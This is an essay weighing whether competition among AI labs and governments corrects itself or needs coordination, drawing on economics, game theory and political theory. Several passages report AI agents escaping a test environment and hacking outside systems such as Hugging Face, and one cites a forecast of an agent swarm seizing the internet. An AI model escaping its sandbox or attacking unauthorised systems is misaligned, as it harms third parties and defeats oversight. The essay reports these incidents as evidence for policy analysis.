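# Whether competition among AI developers and states corrects itself or needs coordinated decisions at the top

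## What competition would have to correct

A handful of competing companies and governments decide how fast artificial intelligence advances. Whether such competition corrects its own mistakes or needs somebody to coordinate it is an old question in economics and politics. It became a practical question for AI in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), asked the leading developers, including his own company Anthropic, to slow down. He was worried because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack.

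Rivals agreed with the essay. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to let in outside evaluators as Anthropic had, Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. President Donald Trump did not agree. On 29 September he promised never to stifle the technology, according to Business Standard's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Later that day he had many of the same executives to lunch at the White House, announced a voluntary safety accord and told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing".

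Trump's position assumes that a company which makes a serious mistake will notice it, suffer for it and stop. Amodei had long hoped for something similar, a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety, but had come to think that some of the slowing would require agreement, first across the industry and then between governments. A third camp distrusted such agreement and called the lab chiefs' new consensus a cartel.

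### The competitors

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Three American labs lead: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta and Musk's xAI follow, and a Meta employee admitted in August that the company still felt behind, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). The lead changes often. OpenAI and Anthropic led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score, for most of 2026. Google took first place in late October, the trade site PYMNTS reported in *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*, but Anthropic had regained it by the end of November. That month the three leading labs released new flagship models within ten days of one another, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

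The leading AI developers have been closely matched for at least two years. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) found that the best model would beat the runner-up only about 55% of the time in a popular ranking based on users' comparisons of two models' answers. Sixteen labs had by then passed the original GPT-4, which had been unmatched a little over a year earlier. Many observers thought that prices barely covered the labs' running costs. Prices that low benefit customers but leave a lab little money to spend on care that its customers cannot see.

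Chinese labs such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu trail American labs, by six to twelve months in most estimates. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found an average gap of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14, in data through the end of 2025. Public tests somewhat understate the gap. Håvard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with secret questions, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. American labs also hold back their best models for months, so ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to Epoch AI's seven. In late November 2026, the best American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are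 under threat as models may fall behind*, although a recent change in how the index works accounts for some of the difference.

The speed of Chinese AI development depends in part on the speed of American development. Chinese labs learn a great deal from American models, partly by training on their outputs (a practice called distillation), and ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind. Policymakers in Washington tend to reason as though the two speeds were independent. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", a remark quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer.

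### The decisions at the top

Ordinary competition corrects most of the mistakes AI developers make. A chatbot that gets arithmetic wrong loses customers to one that gets it right, so governments don't need to intervene. The dispute is about a few choices, here called the top decisions, that only the heads of labs and governments can make.

AI developers decide when to train and release models. In September 2026, OpenAI halted work on its most advanced models after one escaped its testing environment and reached the open internet. It also dropped a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model fell short of the company's safety requirements. Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump* reports both cases. Developers decide whether AI may build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, which Amodei believes has already started across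 the industry. They also decide which military and surveillance uses to allow. In February, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits on surveillance and weapons, and Trump ordered government agencies to stop using the company's products, according to Hindustan Times' *Chips, theft and a shutdown*.

### How a mistake gets corrected

In this dispute, self-correction means that when someone makes an error, the decision-maker finds out, loses something because of it, and changes course before the harm becomes irreversible.

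Competition is very good at correcting slowness. Korinek and Vipra noticed that OpenAI had repeatedly released an update shortly after a rival's model pushed it off the top of the ranking. The error was a weaker product, the ranking revealed it, the threat of losing customers made it costly, and a new model corrected it. Each of these four steps can break down when the error is carelessness.

A company can learn from a mistake only if the mistake leaves it and everyone else able to learn. Amodei grants that the attack by OpenAI's agents did minimal economic damage, but he fears that within six to twelve months an equally wayward but more capable swarm could seize much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. That is one executive's forecast, and he may be wrong about the date. But if the size of the typical mistake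 grows faster than the lessons accumulate, a record of small, survivable failures is little evidence that the next one will be survivable. Errors also cancel out best when many people make different ones, and here a few labs use similar methods and study each other's models.

A warning may never reach the people who could act on it, or they may receive it and ignore it. According to a New York Times report summarised in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

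The costs of a decision may also fall on people other than the decision-maker. Economists call such costs or benefits externalities. When OpenAI's agents broke out of their test in July, they hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose that going fast earns a lab a gain *G* and adds a probability *p* of a disaster that does total damage *L*, of which the lab itself bears a share *s*. A lab that counts only its own money goes fast whenever

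*G* > *p* × *s* × *L*.

If the lab had to count everybody's losses, it would go fast only when *G* > *p* × *L*. With a gain of $1 billion, a 1% chance of disaster, damage of $500 billion and a lab that bears 5% of it, the lab's expected loss is $250 million, so it gains by going fast. The expected loss to everyone is $5 billion. These numbers are invented, but a share well below one is realistic, since no company can lose more than it is worth. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus, as Basu describes it, laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Those risks would fall on people who own no shares and would not gain from the valuation.

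But speed also benefits outsiders. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and a lab that delays such cures does not bear the full harm of the delay, just as it would not bear the full harm of a disaster. Externalities can therefore make a lab too slow as well as too fast, and anyone who argues from them has to say which effect is larger.

The last step is to change course. OpenAI tightened its security after July, suffered another escape in September and halted training again. This can be read generously as the company having corrected itself twice at its own expense, or less generously as the first correction having failed within about two months. A lab may also know what it ought to do but feel unable to do it alone. Amodei holds that American companies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, because if they slowed further, Chinese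 projects that had not slowed would overtake them.

### Why an equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it

Game theory has a standard treatment of that last difficulty. An equilibrium is a state in which no party gains by changing its own conduct alone, and the parties may dislike that state.

In the tables below, two labs each choose whether to be careful or to go fast. The first number in each cell is Lab A's payoff and the second is Lab B's, and higher is better. In every table, each lab gets 4 if both are careful and 2 if both go fast, so both prefer the first outcome to the second. The tables differ only in the payoffs when one lab is careful and the other goes fast.

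Suppose first that care pays anyway, perhaps because customers avoid reckless suppliers:

| | Lab B careful | Lab B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A careful** | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| **Lab A fast** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

Lab A gets one point more by being careful, whatever Lab B does, and the same holds for Lab B. Both labs therefore end up careful without a treaty, a regulator or any communication between them, so trusting competition is justified in this case.

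Now suppose that a careful lab loses everything when its rival goes fast:

| | Lab B careful | Lab B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Lab A fast** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can bring down a stag if everyone holds position but are each tempted to run after a passing hare. It has two equilibria, one in which both labs are careful and one in which both choose speed. If Lab A expects Lab B to be careful, it does better by being careful too (4 against 3), and if it expects Lab B to choose speed, it does better by choosing speed (2 against 0). With these payoffs, Lab A should be careful only if it thinks Lab B is at least two-thirds likely to be careful. The labs' interests don't really conflict, but each lacks assurance that the other will be careful, and a trustworthy way to look inside each other's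 operations might be enough to provide it.

Raise the reward for going fast alone from 3 to 5, and the situation changes again:

| | Lab B careful | Lab B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Lab A fast** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, Lab A does better by going fast whether Lab B is careful (5 against 4) or goes fast (2 against 0). The same is true for Lab B, so both go fast and get 2, when they could have had 4 by both being careful. Assurance doesn't help, because a lab does better by racing even when it is certain its rival will be careful. The payoffs have to change. A penalty on going fast of between 1 and 2 points creates a stag hunt, in which each lab does better by being careful if the other is careful too. A penalty above 2 makes being careful the better choice whatever the other lab does.

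It is unclear which payoff table the real labs face. Altman's reply to Amodei, that OpenAI would do the same, sounds like a stag hunt, in which a hunter stays put after hearing a neighbour promise to do so. But endorsing an essay requires no sacrifice, and according to IBTimes Australia, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new products in the first half of October. Those releases are weaker evidence of bad faith than they seem, because Amodei had asked for slower growth in capability and time for checks, not an end to releases. The labs may also disagree about the payoffs. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia played down the danger of runaway AI, and someone who thinks a race is harmless won't see a dilemma.

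Two-by-two tables also leave out much, including third parties, governments and how labs compete again with every new model. Repetition can help, because a lab that expects retaliation next year may cooperate this year, provided that no single round can decide the competition for good.

### Prices, deals, votes and commands

The penalty that turns a race into something better could come from several places. In *Politics, Economics, and Welfare* (1953), the political scientist Robert Dahl and the economist Charles Lindblom distinguished four ways a society controls its large decisions, all of which actual societies use at once. In the price system, buyers and sellers steer each other through what they will pay. Bargaining is control among leaders, each of whom has something the others want. Polyarchy, a word they coined, is control of leaders by ordinary citizens, chiefly through elections.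 Hierarchy is control by leaders through command.

People who expect AI competition to correct itself have in mind prices, bargaining and votes, none of which needs a person at the top who knows the right answer. Customers and investors can leave a careless lab. A lab can refuse a government's terms, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon, and a government can retaliate, as Trump did. Voters can punish politicians, and they have already had an effect on one issue, data centres, which are easier to object to because people can see them. Opposition to data centres has grown in both parties, and Trump said after the White House lunch that the executives had agreed to address it.

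Hierarchy is the disputed one, and there is already an example of it in AI. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released a model called Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off everyone who was not an American citizen. Anthropic could not easily check its users' nationality, so it shut the model down worldwide until the government relented and access returned on 1 July. The administration cited a technique for getting dangerous information out of the model, but some observers blamed the quarrel over the Pentagon instead. The speed of the order will encourage people who want someone at the top to be able to stop a dangerous model, while the difficulty of telling what it was for will concern people who fear the coordinator.

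People who trust competition and people who want coordination disagree about which of the three games the labs and the states are playing, and whether fear of a shared disaster is enough to change it. They disagree about whether customers, investors, voters and rival powers can punish whoever makes a mistake while there is still time to stop. They also disagree about whether a failure that spreads, say from a lab to the markets or from the markets to an army, sets off corrections or more failures. Those who fear the coordinator ask what would correct an error made at the top, where no competitor is left to profit from pointing it out. Everyone also has to account for the Chinese labs, which are some months behind, and for whether anyone could check that a distant rival had kept to a limit.

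## The case that competition corrects itself

Defenders of the view that AI competition corrects itself usually argue that no executive or regulator knows enough to choose the right speed for AI, so a society does better when many people try different things and bear the consequences of their own errors. A person can accept this argument without having much faith in the competitors. Economists and political theorists worked out versions of it for markets, bargaining and elections long before anyone applied it to AI, and each version holds only under its own conditions.

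### Prices

Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist, wrote *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) in reply to the many colleagues who thought a planning board with good statistics could run an economy. He argued that much of the knowledge an economy runs on never gets into statistics. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is idle this week. Prices let strangers act on such knowledge without having it. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin, the price rises and users all over the world economise on it, although hardly any of them know what happened. A manufacturer who ignores the price pays more than a rival who switches to something else.

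Much of what matters about an AI system is also local knowledge. Epic, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and swamped doctors with false alerts, according to *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. A hospital can stop paying for such a tool without diagnosing the fault. The same reasoning favours letting many people use a model early. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay with ties to the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, argues that even extensive testing by developers often misses faults that a much larger public finds after release.

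In the AI version of Hayek's argument, customers leave a lab whose models are unreliable, insurers charge it more, and courts make it pay for the damage. Each of them knows something the lab's executives don't, and acts on it in a way that costs the lab money, which the executives can't ignore.

Competition also brings to market inventions that a dominant company would rather withhold. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) gives the example of Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone monopoly AT&T. Bell Labs invented the answering machine and the speakerphone, but AT&T kept both off the market because it feared they would hurt its business. In 1956 an antitrust settlement made AT&T license more than 7,800 patents to anyone who wanted them. Follow-on invention outside telecommunications then rose by 15%, without any central authority having to know which patents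 were valuable.

For competition to correct itself, new companies must be able to enter the market, and the companies in it must differ. Corrigan doubts that the AI market meets either condition, because a few rich firms control the computing power and the routes to customers, and all of them have spent years building ever-larger language models. He fears a "digital monoculture" in which every developer has the same blind spots. Hayek's argument would be much weaker in such a market, because ten labs making the same mistake produce little more information than one.

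Competition can also become too intense. Corrigan cites a well-known finding that innovation first rises with competition and then falls, because companies with thin profits can't afford to experiment. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, applies similar reasoning to caution. Monitoring a model closely during training costs money, and delaying a release when something looks wrong costs more, so a lab needs a lead and some market power to afford either. He argues that if the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored Decker's post, though he promised that his views were independent of it. Both writers want to keep rivalry, but Corrigan wants the government to make the market more competitive, which on Decker's account could leave less money for safety.

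Self-correction also requires that prices can reflect the relevant knowledge. The economist Tyler Cowen has challenged people who worry about AI to turn their fears into predictions that one could invest in, reasoning that if they know something the market doesn't, they should be able to profit from it. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, replied that most of the investment advice he had received from such people was to buy, and that it had paid off well. They believe that AI will become transformative and also that it has some chance of killing everyone, and the first belief matters far more to an investor. Because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will end, a share price can rise on the promise of AI while reflecting very little of the danger.

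Interest rates give Cowen's side a decent answer. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish have argued that people who expect either extinction or sudden riches have little reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them higher rates. Long-term rates could therefore partly reflect the risk of disaster. But a high rate wouldn't show which outcome people expected or which lab was being careless, and a price would have to identify the careless lab to correct anyone.

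### The race to the top

Labs also compete for staff, and Amodei's race to the top uses that competition. In a follow-up essay in November 2026, he wrote that many recruits join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason, and he reports that after a few such messages the other companies almost always become more interested in it. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

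This mechanism corrects an error without requiring a disaster first. A lab that neglects safety loses a researcher it wanted, learns why, and can copy the practice. But Amodei is describing the success of his own strategy, and a rival can adopt a practice for show. The mechanism depends on talented people who care about safety and have several offers, and on practices that outsiders can tell apart from imitations. It also requires Anthropic to stay near the front of the race it is trying to improve, since a lab far behind would impress few recruits.

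This pattern held in September 2026, when Anthropic offered outside evaluators and OpenAI copied it within days. Amodei still thinks the race to the top is worth running and presents his plan for slower development as a way to strengthen it. But it is easier for a company to lead by example by working carefully than by slowing down.

Investors may not reward a company that sets an example by slowing down. Altman told interviewers that month that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, and that a private company can make decisions that don't necessarily serve the business or its shareholders, according to ynet's *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף*, an Israeli news report. He meant this as reassurance, but it implies that public shareholders might punish a company for the caution that would attract recruits.

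### Bargaining

James Madison, one of the main drafters of the American constitution, did not expect officials to behave well, so he wanted a system that could benefit from their virtue without depending on it. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote in *Federalist* No. 51 (1788). Each branch was to have both the legal means and the personal motive to resist the others, so that a president who overreached would meet legislators defending their own power.

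John Kenneth Galbraith found something similar in the economy. By the time he wrote *American Capitalism* (1952), a few companies dominated many American industries, which was a problem for anyone who relied on competition among sellers to restrain them. Galbraith thought the unions and customers they bargained with often restrained them instead, and he called this countervailing power. Strong steel companies had met strong steel unions, and large retail chains could make manufacturers sell to them cheaply. Countervailing power doesn't require many sellers, so it fits AI better than Hayek's argument does. A handful of labs deal with the cloud companies that rent them computing power, chipmakers, large corporate customers and the American government, and any of these can refuse a deal.

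Galbraith warned that countervailing power may not grow by itself, and that some groups, such as farmers and unorganised workers, needed the government's help to build it. He also warned that it fails when demand exceeds supply, because a buyer who can easily be replaced has no leverage. If more companies want the best models than the available chips can serve, customers will queue for access instead of demanding more careful testing.

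In *The Intelligence of Democracy* (1965), Charles Lindblom argued that people can coordinate their decisions without a coordinator and without agreeing on a goal. Each adapts to what the others have done, bargains with them, or threatens them, a process he called partisan mutual adjustment. Nobody needs to foresee every consequence of a policy, because if an agency overlooks one, the people it hurts will complain, and the agency or one of its rivals will deal with it in the next round.

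The June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 looks like a fairly ordinary example of Lindblom's process. The government gave way within weeks, and neither side needed to understand the whole situation. But the process only works if the people who get hurt are organised enough to object and the steps are small enough to reverse, which is why Lindblom favoured incremental policy. The government could restore access to a model, but nobody can recall one after strangers have downloaded its files.

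In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Dean Ball (2026), who works at OpenAI but was writing for himself, applies Madison's idea to AI. He points out that the American founders, who borrowed their metaphors from Newton's physics, wanted strong bodies to hold each other in place as planets and moons do, rather than to scatter power as widely as possible. Ball wants the same for AI. He wants neither a single actor or small group that can dominate the rest nor a world in which any malicious individual can easily harm millions. He accepts that a small but serious class of risks calls for collective action, which he would keep as narrow as possible. He mentions the Hugging Face attack as a reminder that some dangers don't start with a malicious human, so spreading out power doesn't remove them.

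Ball also explains how AI could undermine the bargaining he admires. Rulers have always needed soldiers to obey, officials to administer and workers to pay taxes, and these people could extract concessions in return. A state with autonomous weapons, an automated bureaucracy and revenue from data centres would need far fewer of them. Citizens might keep the right to vote but lose the power that made rulers respect it. Bargaining requires each party to have something the others want, and in this account that becomes less true as AI improves.

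In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that AI skilled at the military and security side of coding is much less of a problem if many firms sell similar abilities to most customers, because the victim of an attack can then buy the same skills as the attacker. He grants that one AI far better than the others at this could upset the balance of power, so his argument depends on the leading labs staying close together. They have so far, but a small lead could grow quickly once AI builds its successors.

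AI may also make it easier to reach bargains. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* imagines personal AI agents that find and negotiate deals with little effort, and programs that can read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. In a stag hunt, reading the code could give each side the assurance it lacks that the other will cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, the programs would also need to bind themselves to their promises.

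### Votes

Anthony Downs treated elections as a market in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). He assumed that parties adopt whatever policies will win them office. For example, suppose voters are spread evenly along a line from 0, no limits on AI, to 100, a complete ban, and each votes for the nearer party. If one party stands at 20 and the other at 60, the first gets only the voters below 40 and loses with 40% of the vote. If it moves to 50, it gets everyone below 55 and wins with 55%. Its opponent then has to move as well, and both end up near the middle voter.

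In this model, policy follows public opinion even if neither party cares about AI. If the middle voter wants limits at 65 after an accident, a party that stays at 50 will lose to one that moves. There is some evidence that real policy behaves this way. In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro studied several hundred shifts in American opinion between 1935 and 1979 and found that when policy also changed, it moved in the same direction about two-thirds of the time. In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), Christopher Wlezien found that public demand for more defence spending fell after spending had risen. This fits the idea of self-correction, because voters eased off once they got the change they had pushed for.

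Downs gave the main reason to doubt that elections will correct AI policy. One vote almost never decides an election, so voters have little reason to study a complicated subject, and Downs concluded that much of the public would stay ignorant. The companies that a policy affects, however, have strong reason to study it. Elections also combine hundreds of questions into one choice. A voter who wants slower AI development but agrees with a party on taxes, immigration and health care will probably vote for that party anyway. Votes can correct an AI policy only if people notice the problem and care about it more than most other issues before an election that comes early enough to fix it.

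### Today's defenders

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote the best-known popular versions of the market argument. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) repeats Hayek's claim that central planners know too little to plan well, and adds that any slowdown in AI will lead to deaths that the technology could have prevented. A few months earlier, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he proposed letting both large companies and startups build AI as fast as they could, but not letting the large ones form a government-protected cartel. Amodei partly agrees, in that he thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones.

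In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups. Their firm invests in startups, so they have a financial interest in this claim. But they have a point about correction, because a rule that only a giant company can afford to follow removes some of the competitors that might have exposed that company's mistakes.

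Cowen relies less on entrepreneurs than on the slowness of everything else. When a friend asked in the summer of 2026 what could stop or significantly slow AI, Cowen answered, "Not much." He thinks a large AI company may well go bankrupt, but he expects the groundwork for AI to survive its investors' mistakes, just as Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com bubble burst. When an AI-focused hedge fund lost $35 billion in two weeks in July, he wasn't particularly worried.

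Cowen expects AI's effects on society to arrive gradually. *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025) starts from the cost disease described by the economists William Baumol and William Bowen, in which sectors whose productivity hardly grows become a larger part of the economy over time. Cowen argues that many of these sectors depend on government money and will adopt AI slowly or badly. In a 2026 keynote, he estimated that AI would raise annual growth from about 2% to about 2.5%, according to the blog post *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026).

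Cowen thinks the United States already constrains AI to some degree. In *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation* (2026), he lists older laws that set general principles of liability, the laws of a few states, and an "off the books" arrangement in which the big labs keep national security officials informed of their progress. He is much less keen on formal brakes because, according to the summary of his March column in The Free Press, America's enemies would not apply them. An informal arrangement can adapt quickly, but it leaves outsiders with no rule to hold anyone to.

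Other defenders put more weight on institutions. According to the forum post *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI*, the economist John Cochrane prefers the rule of law, competition and stronger democratic institutions to regulation that tries to prevent problems in advance. One reader of the post agreed that governments would regulate AI badly but wanted an international pause, arguing that stopping everything takes less technical competence than supervising it.

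David Sacks drew the simplest conclusion from the market argument. ynet reported that he wrote, after Amodei's essay, that companies that truly want to slow down should do so without asking permission, and that their request for a legal framework in which to coordinate could look like extortion of the public. Altman partly agreed, saying that the labs need not wait for a law or an antitrust exemption, although an international agreement would require Washington's help. OpenAI had stopped much of its development work for two weeks in August, after the Hugging Face attack. It now writes a safety case, a document explaining why it is safe to proceed, before any training run that it expects to raise capabilities sharply. If the labs are in a stag hunt, Sacks's challenge works well against one that is using its rivals as an excuse, but in a prisoner's dilemma it amounts to asking the most careful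 company to lose to its rivals.

Kapoor and Narayanan also defend slowness, but they are much less content with things as they are. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a research organisation, STABL, and place themselves between two camps. One expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. They include some of AI's harshest critics in this camp, because those critics also treat how fast capabilities improve as nearly all that matters. The other camp wants to protect existing institutions from change. The three researchers expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will change more slowly and so set the pace of change in society.

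Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials take years, so cures will reach patients more slowly than AI finds them. They also ask how to speed up trials, for instance by testing drugs in computer simulations, and what regulators would have to change. They think institutions stabilise society but need serious reform. They also want many defences against AI's dangers, of which alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) is only one. The most neglected defence is resilience, the capacity to absorb a failure and recover.

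This is the most persuasive modern position on harms that arise when people adopt AI systems. A hospital that takes three years to buy a system can learn in that time whether it failed elsewhere. But OpenAI's agents attacked from inside a test, before anyone had adopted them, and slow adoption offers no protection against that. Kapoor and colleagues can answer that resilience, such as better-secured computers, protects people whichever lab makes the mistake. But it has to be in place beforehand, and a company that secures its computers also protects others who don't pay for that security, so competition alone may supply too little.

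They also doubt that AI can yet carry out open-ended research, though they acknowledge rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify and see a growing gap between the two kinds of work. When they had experts review papers written by the leading AI agents, the experts unambiguously rejected them. How reassuring this is depends on how much of the work of building a better model is easy to verify. A good deal of it is, such as making training code run faster, and Amodei believes that AI has already sped up progress across the industry. So an AI could speed up its own development a great deal without being able to write a good paper.

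### Who pays for a disaster

The externality described earlier is a problem for all the market arguments. The lab in that example went fast to gain $1 billion, despite adding a 1% chance of a $500 billion disaster, because it would bear only 5% of the damage.

Defenders of competition can reasonably reply that courts can raise the lab's share of the damage. The share doesn't have to reach 100%, because the lab should slow down once its expected loss exceeds its gain, which here happens when it bears more than a fifth of the damage, or $100 billion. Labs whose owners hope for valuations in the trillions have that much to lose. Liability also uses dispersed knowledge in the way Hayek described. A regulator has to decide in advance which precautions make sense, whereas a lab that expects to pay for accidents will look for the cheapest precautions itself.

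Insurance makes a lab pay every year for the risk of a disaster. Suppose the law requires a lab to carry $200 billion of cover, and careful testing cuts the yearly chance of disaster from 1% to 0.2%. An insurer that charges only for expected losses would charge the lab $2 billion a year without the testing and $400 million with it. Careful testing would therefore save the lab $1.6 billion a year in premiums. The insurer would also have a reason to send inspectors, as American boiler insurers did from the 1860s.

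The reply weakens as disasters get rarer and larger. If the example instead has a 0.1% chance of a $5 trillion disaster, the expected cost to everyone is still $5 billion, but a $1 billion gain is worth the risk to the lab unless it stands to lose at least $1 trillion. A lab worth $200 billion expects to lose only $200 million, so it goes fast. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, because a court cannot take more than it has. Even a very valuable lab may be judgment-proof, since most of its value consists of expected future profits, which a catastrophe would wipe out before any court could collect them. Insurers also have limited funds, and they set premiums from past claims, which don't exist for this kind of disaster.

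The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a way round this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a smaller accident reveals that a lab risked a disaster, courts would charge the lab for that risk. Suppose the carelessness that adds a 0.1% chance of the $5 trillion disaster also has a 10% chance of causing a $1 billion accident. To charge the lab for the missing $5 billion of expected harm, a court would add $50 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident occurred. An incident like the attack on Hugging Face, which did little damage but had alarming implications, would then become very expensive. However, the US Supreme Court indicated in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm, and this award would be fifty times.

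After Sacks replied to Amodei, the guests on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discussed whether product liability is already enough. Amodei wants to keep it, and wrote in November that obeying a new AI law should not shield a company from lawsuits. He would hold labs responsible when they fail to take reasonable care, but he doesn't think liability is enough on its own. Under that standard, a lab could take reasonable care, still cause a disaster and owe nothing. Making labs pay regardless of fault would close that gap but discourage useful models, because a lab would pay for the harm its models do and receive only part of the benefit.

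## The case that interdependence defeats self-correction

Courts, insurers, rivals and voters can correct a lab only if they are reasonably independent of it and act before the damage is beyond repair. The sociologists Karl Mannheim and C. Wright Mills argued in the mid-twentieth century that modern societies no longer met these conditions for their largest decisions. People who doubt that AI competition will correct itself now use much the same argument.

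### Mannheim's railway

In *Man and Society in an Age of Reconstruction* (1940), Mannheim set out what he called the principle of increasing interdependence. He wrote that when he was young, millions could starve in Russia without much disturbing the rest of the world, but that by the 1930s, overproduction in one market ruined people in others, and one country's political madness decided the fate of its neighbours. He compared railways with stagecoaches. A stagecoach accident holds up one coach, and everybody expects delays anyway, while an accident on a well-run railway disrupts traffic all along the line. He thought efficiency had used up the slack that used to absorb small errors, though he didn't want to go back to stagecoaches.

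Mannheim also thought that fewer and fewer people understood the whole, because industry organised millions of people into processes whose purpose most of them never needed to know. Understanding how events are connected was left to a small group in command. This challenges Hayek, whose shipper and foreman know things that no planner knows. Mannheim could grant that and still object that no shipper or foreman knows how everybody's actions combine. Hayek would answer that nobody has to, because prices coordinate those actions. That works for tin, but no price reflects how much a lab's next release raises the chance of an arms race.

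Mannheim concluded that the large decisions had to be planned. In *Diagnosis of our time*, written during the war, he said that Germany, Russia, Britain and America were all moving towards "a kind of planned society", and that the open question was whether the planning would be good or bad. By good planning he meant control of a few key positions that left people free elsewhere. He admitted that he had no satisfying answer to the question of who would plan the planners. The philosopher Karl Popper attacked him in *The Poverty of Historicism*, arguing that a planner who changes everything at once cannot learn from mistakes, because nobody can tell which change caused which result. Interdependence also strengthens Popper's objection, because if everything affects everything else, the planner has as much trouble tracing consequences as anyone.

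### Mills on the middle and the top

American political scientists of the 1950s mostly described their country as a balance among many groups, none strong enough to dominate. Mills (1956), in *The Power Elite*, agreed that such a balance existed but thought it covered only the middle levels of power, where farmers, unions, retailers and their representatives in Congress checked one another. A congressman spent his time looking for favours he could do for one local interest without hurting another.

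Mills denied that these people had much to do with the decisions that mattered most. He asked what insurance agents, or even Congress, had contributed to the decision to build and drop the atomic bomb. Presidents had traded destroyers to Britain and committed troops to Europe by executive action. When a crisis over Formosa (now Taiwan) came close to war in 1955, Congress left it to the executive almost without debate.

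Mills argued that a balance needs many roughly equal, independent units, and that early nineteenth-century America had them, since perhaps four-fifths of its free white population were independent proprietors of some kind. By the 1950s, in his account, a few corporations led the economy, the executive had outgrown Congress, and the farmers and unions who were supposed to pressure the government had come to depend on it. "The old lobby, visible or invisible, is now the visible government," he wrote.

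The heads of the economy, the state and the military had also become entangled with one another. Military contracts kept large companies busy, company executives ran the Defense Department, and officials judged almost every political question by its bearing on the Soviet threat. Because decisions in each domain affected the others, leaders looked for successors who knew more than one. As people moved between domains, the leaders became more alike. Mills insisted that none of this required a conspiracy. The leaders quarrelled, and he called their alliance uneasy, but they took one another's assumptions for granted.

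Mills also noticed that the theory of balance looks most convincing over short periods. In a single election, dozens of forces push in different directions, but over thirty years they do little to change the framework around them. Following the AI labs week by week, as they pass one another in the rankings, gives a similarly short-term view.

Mills did not draw Mannheim's conclusion. He thought the people at the top were already coordinated and the problem was that they answered to nobody. He wanted a public that could hold them to account. People who cite him in favour of coordinating the AI labs are therefore using only his explanation of why balance fails.

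### The pluralist reply

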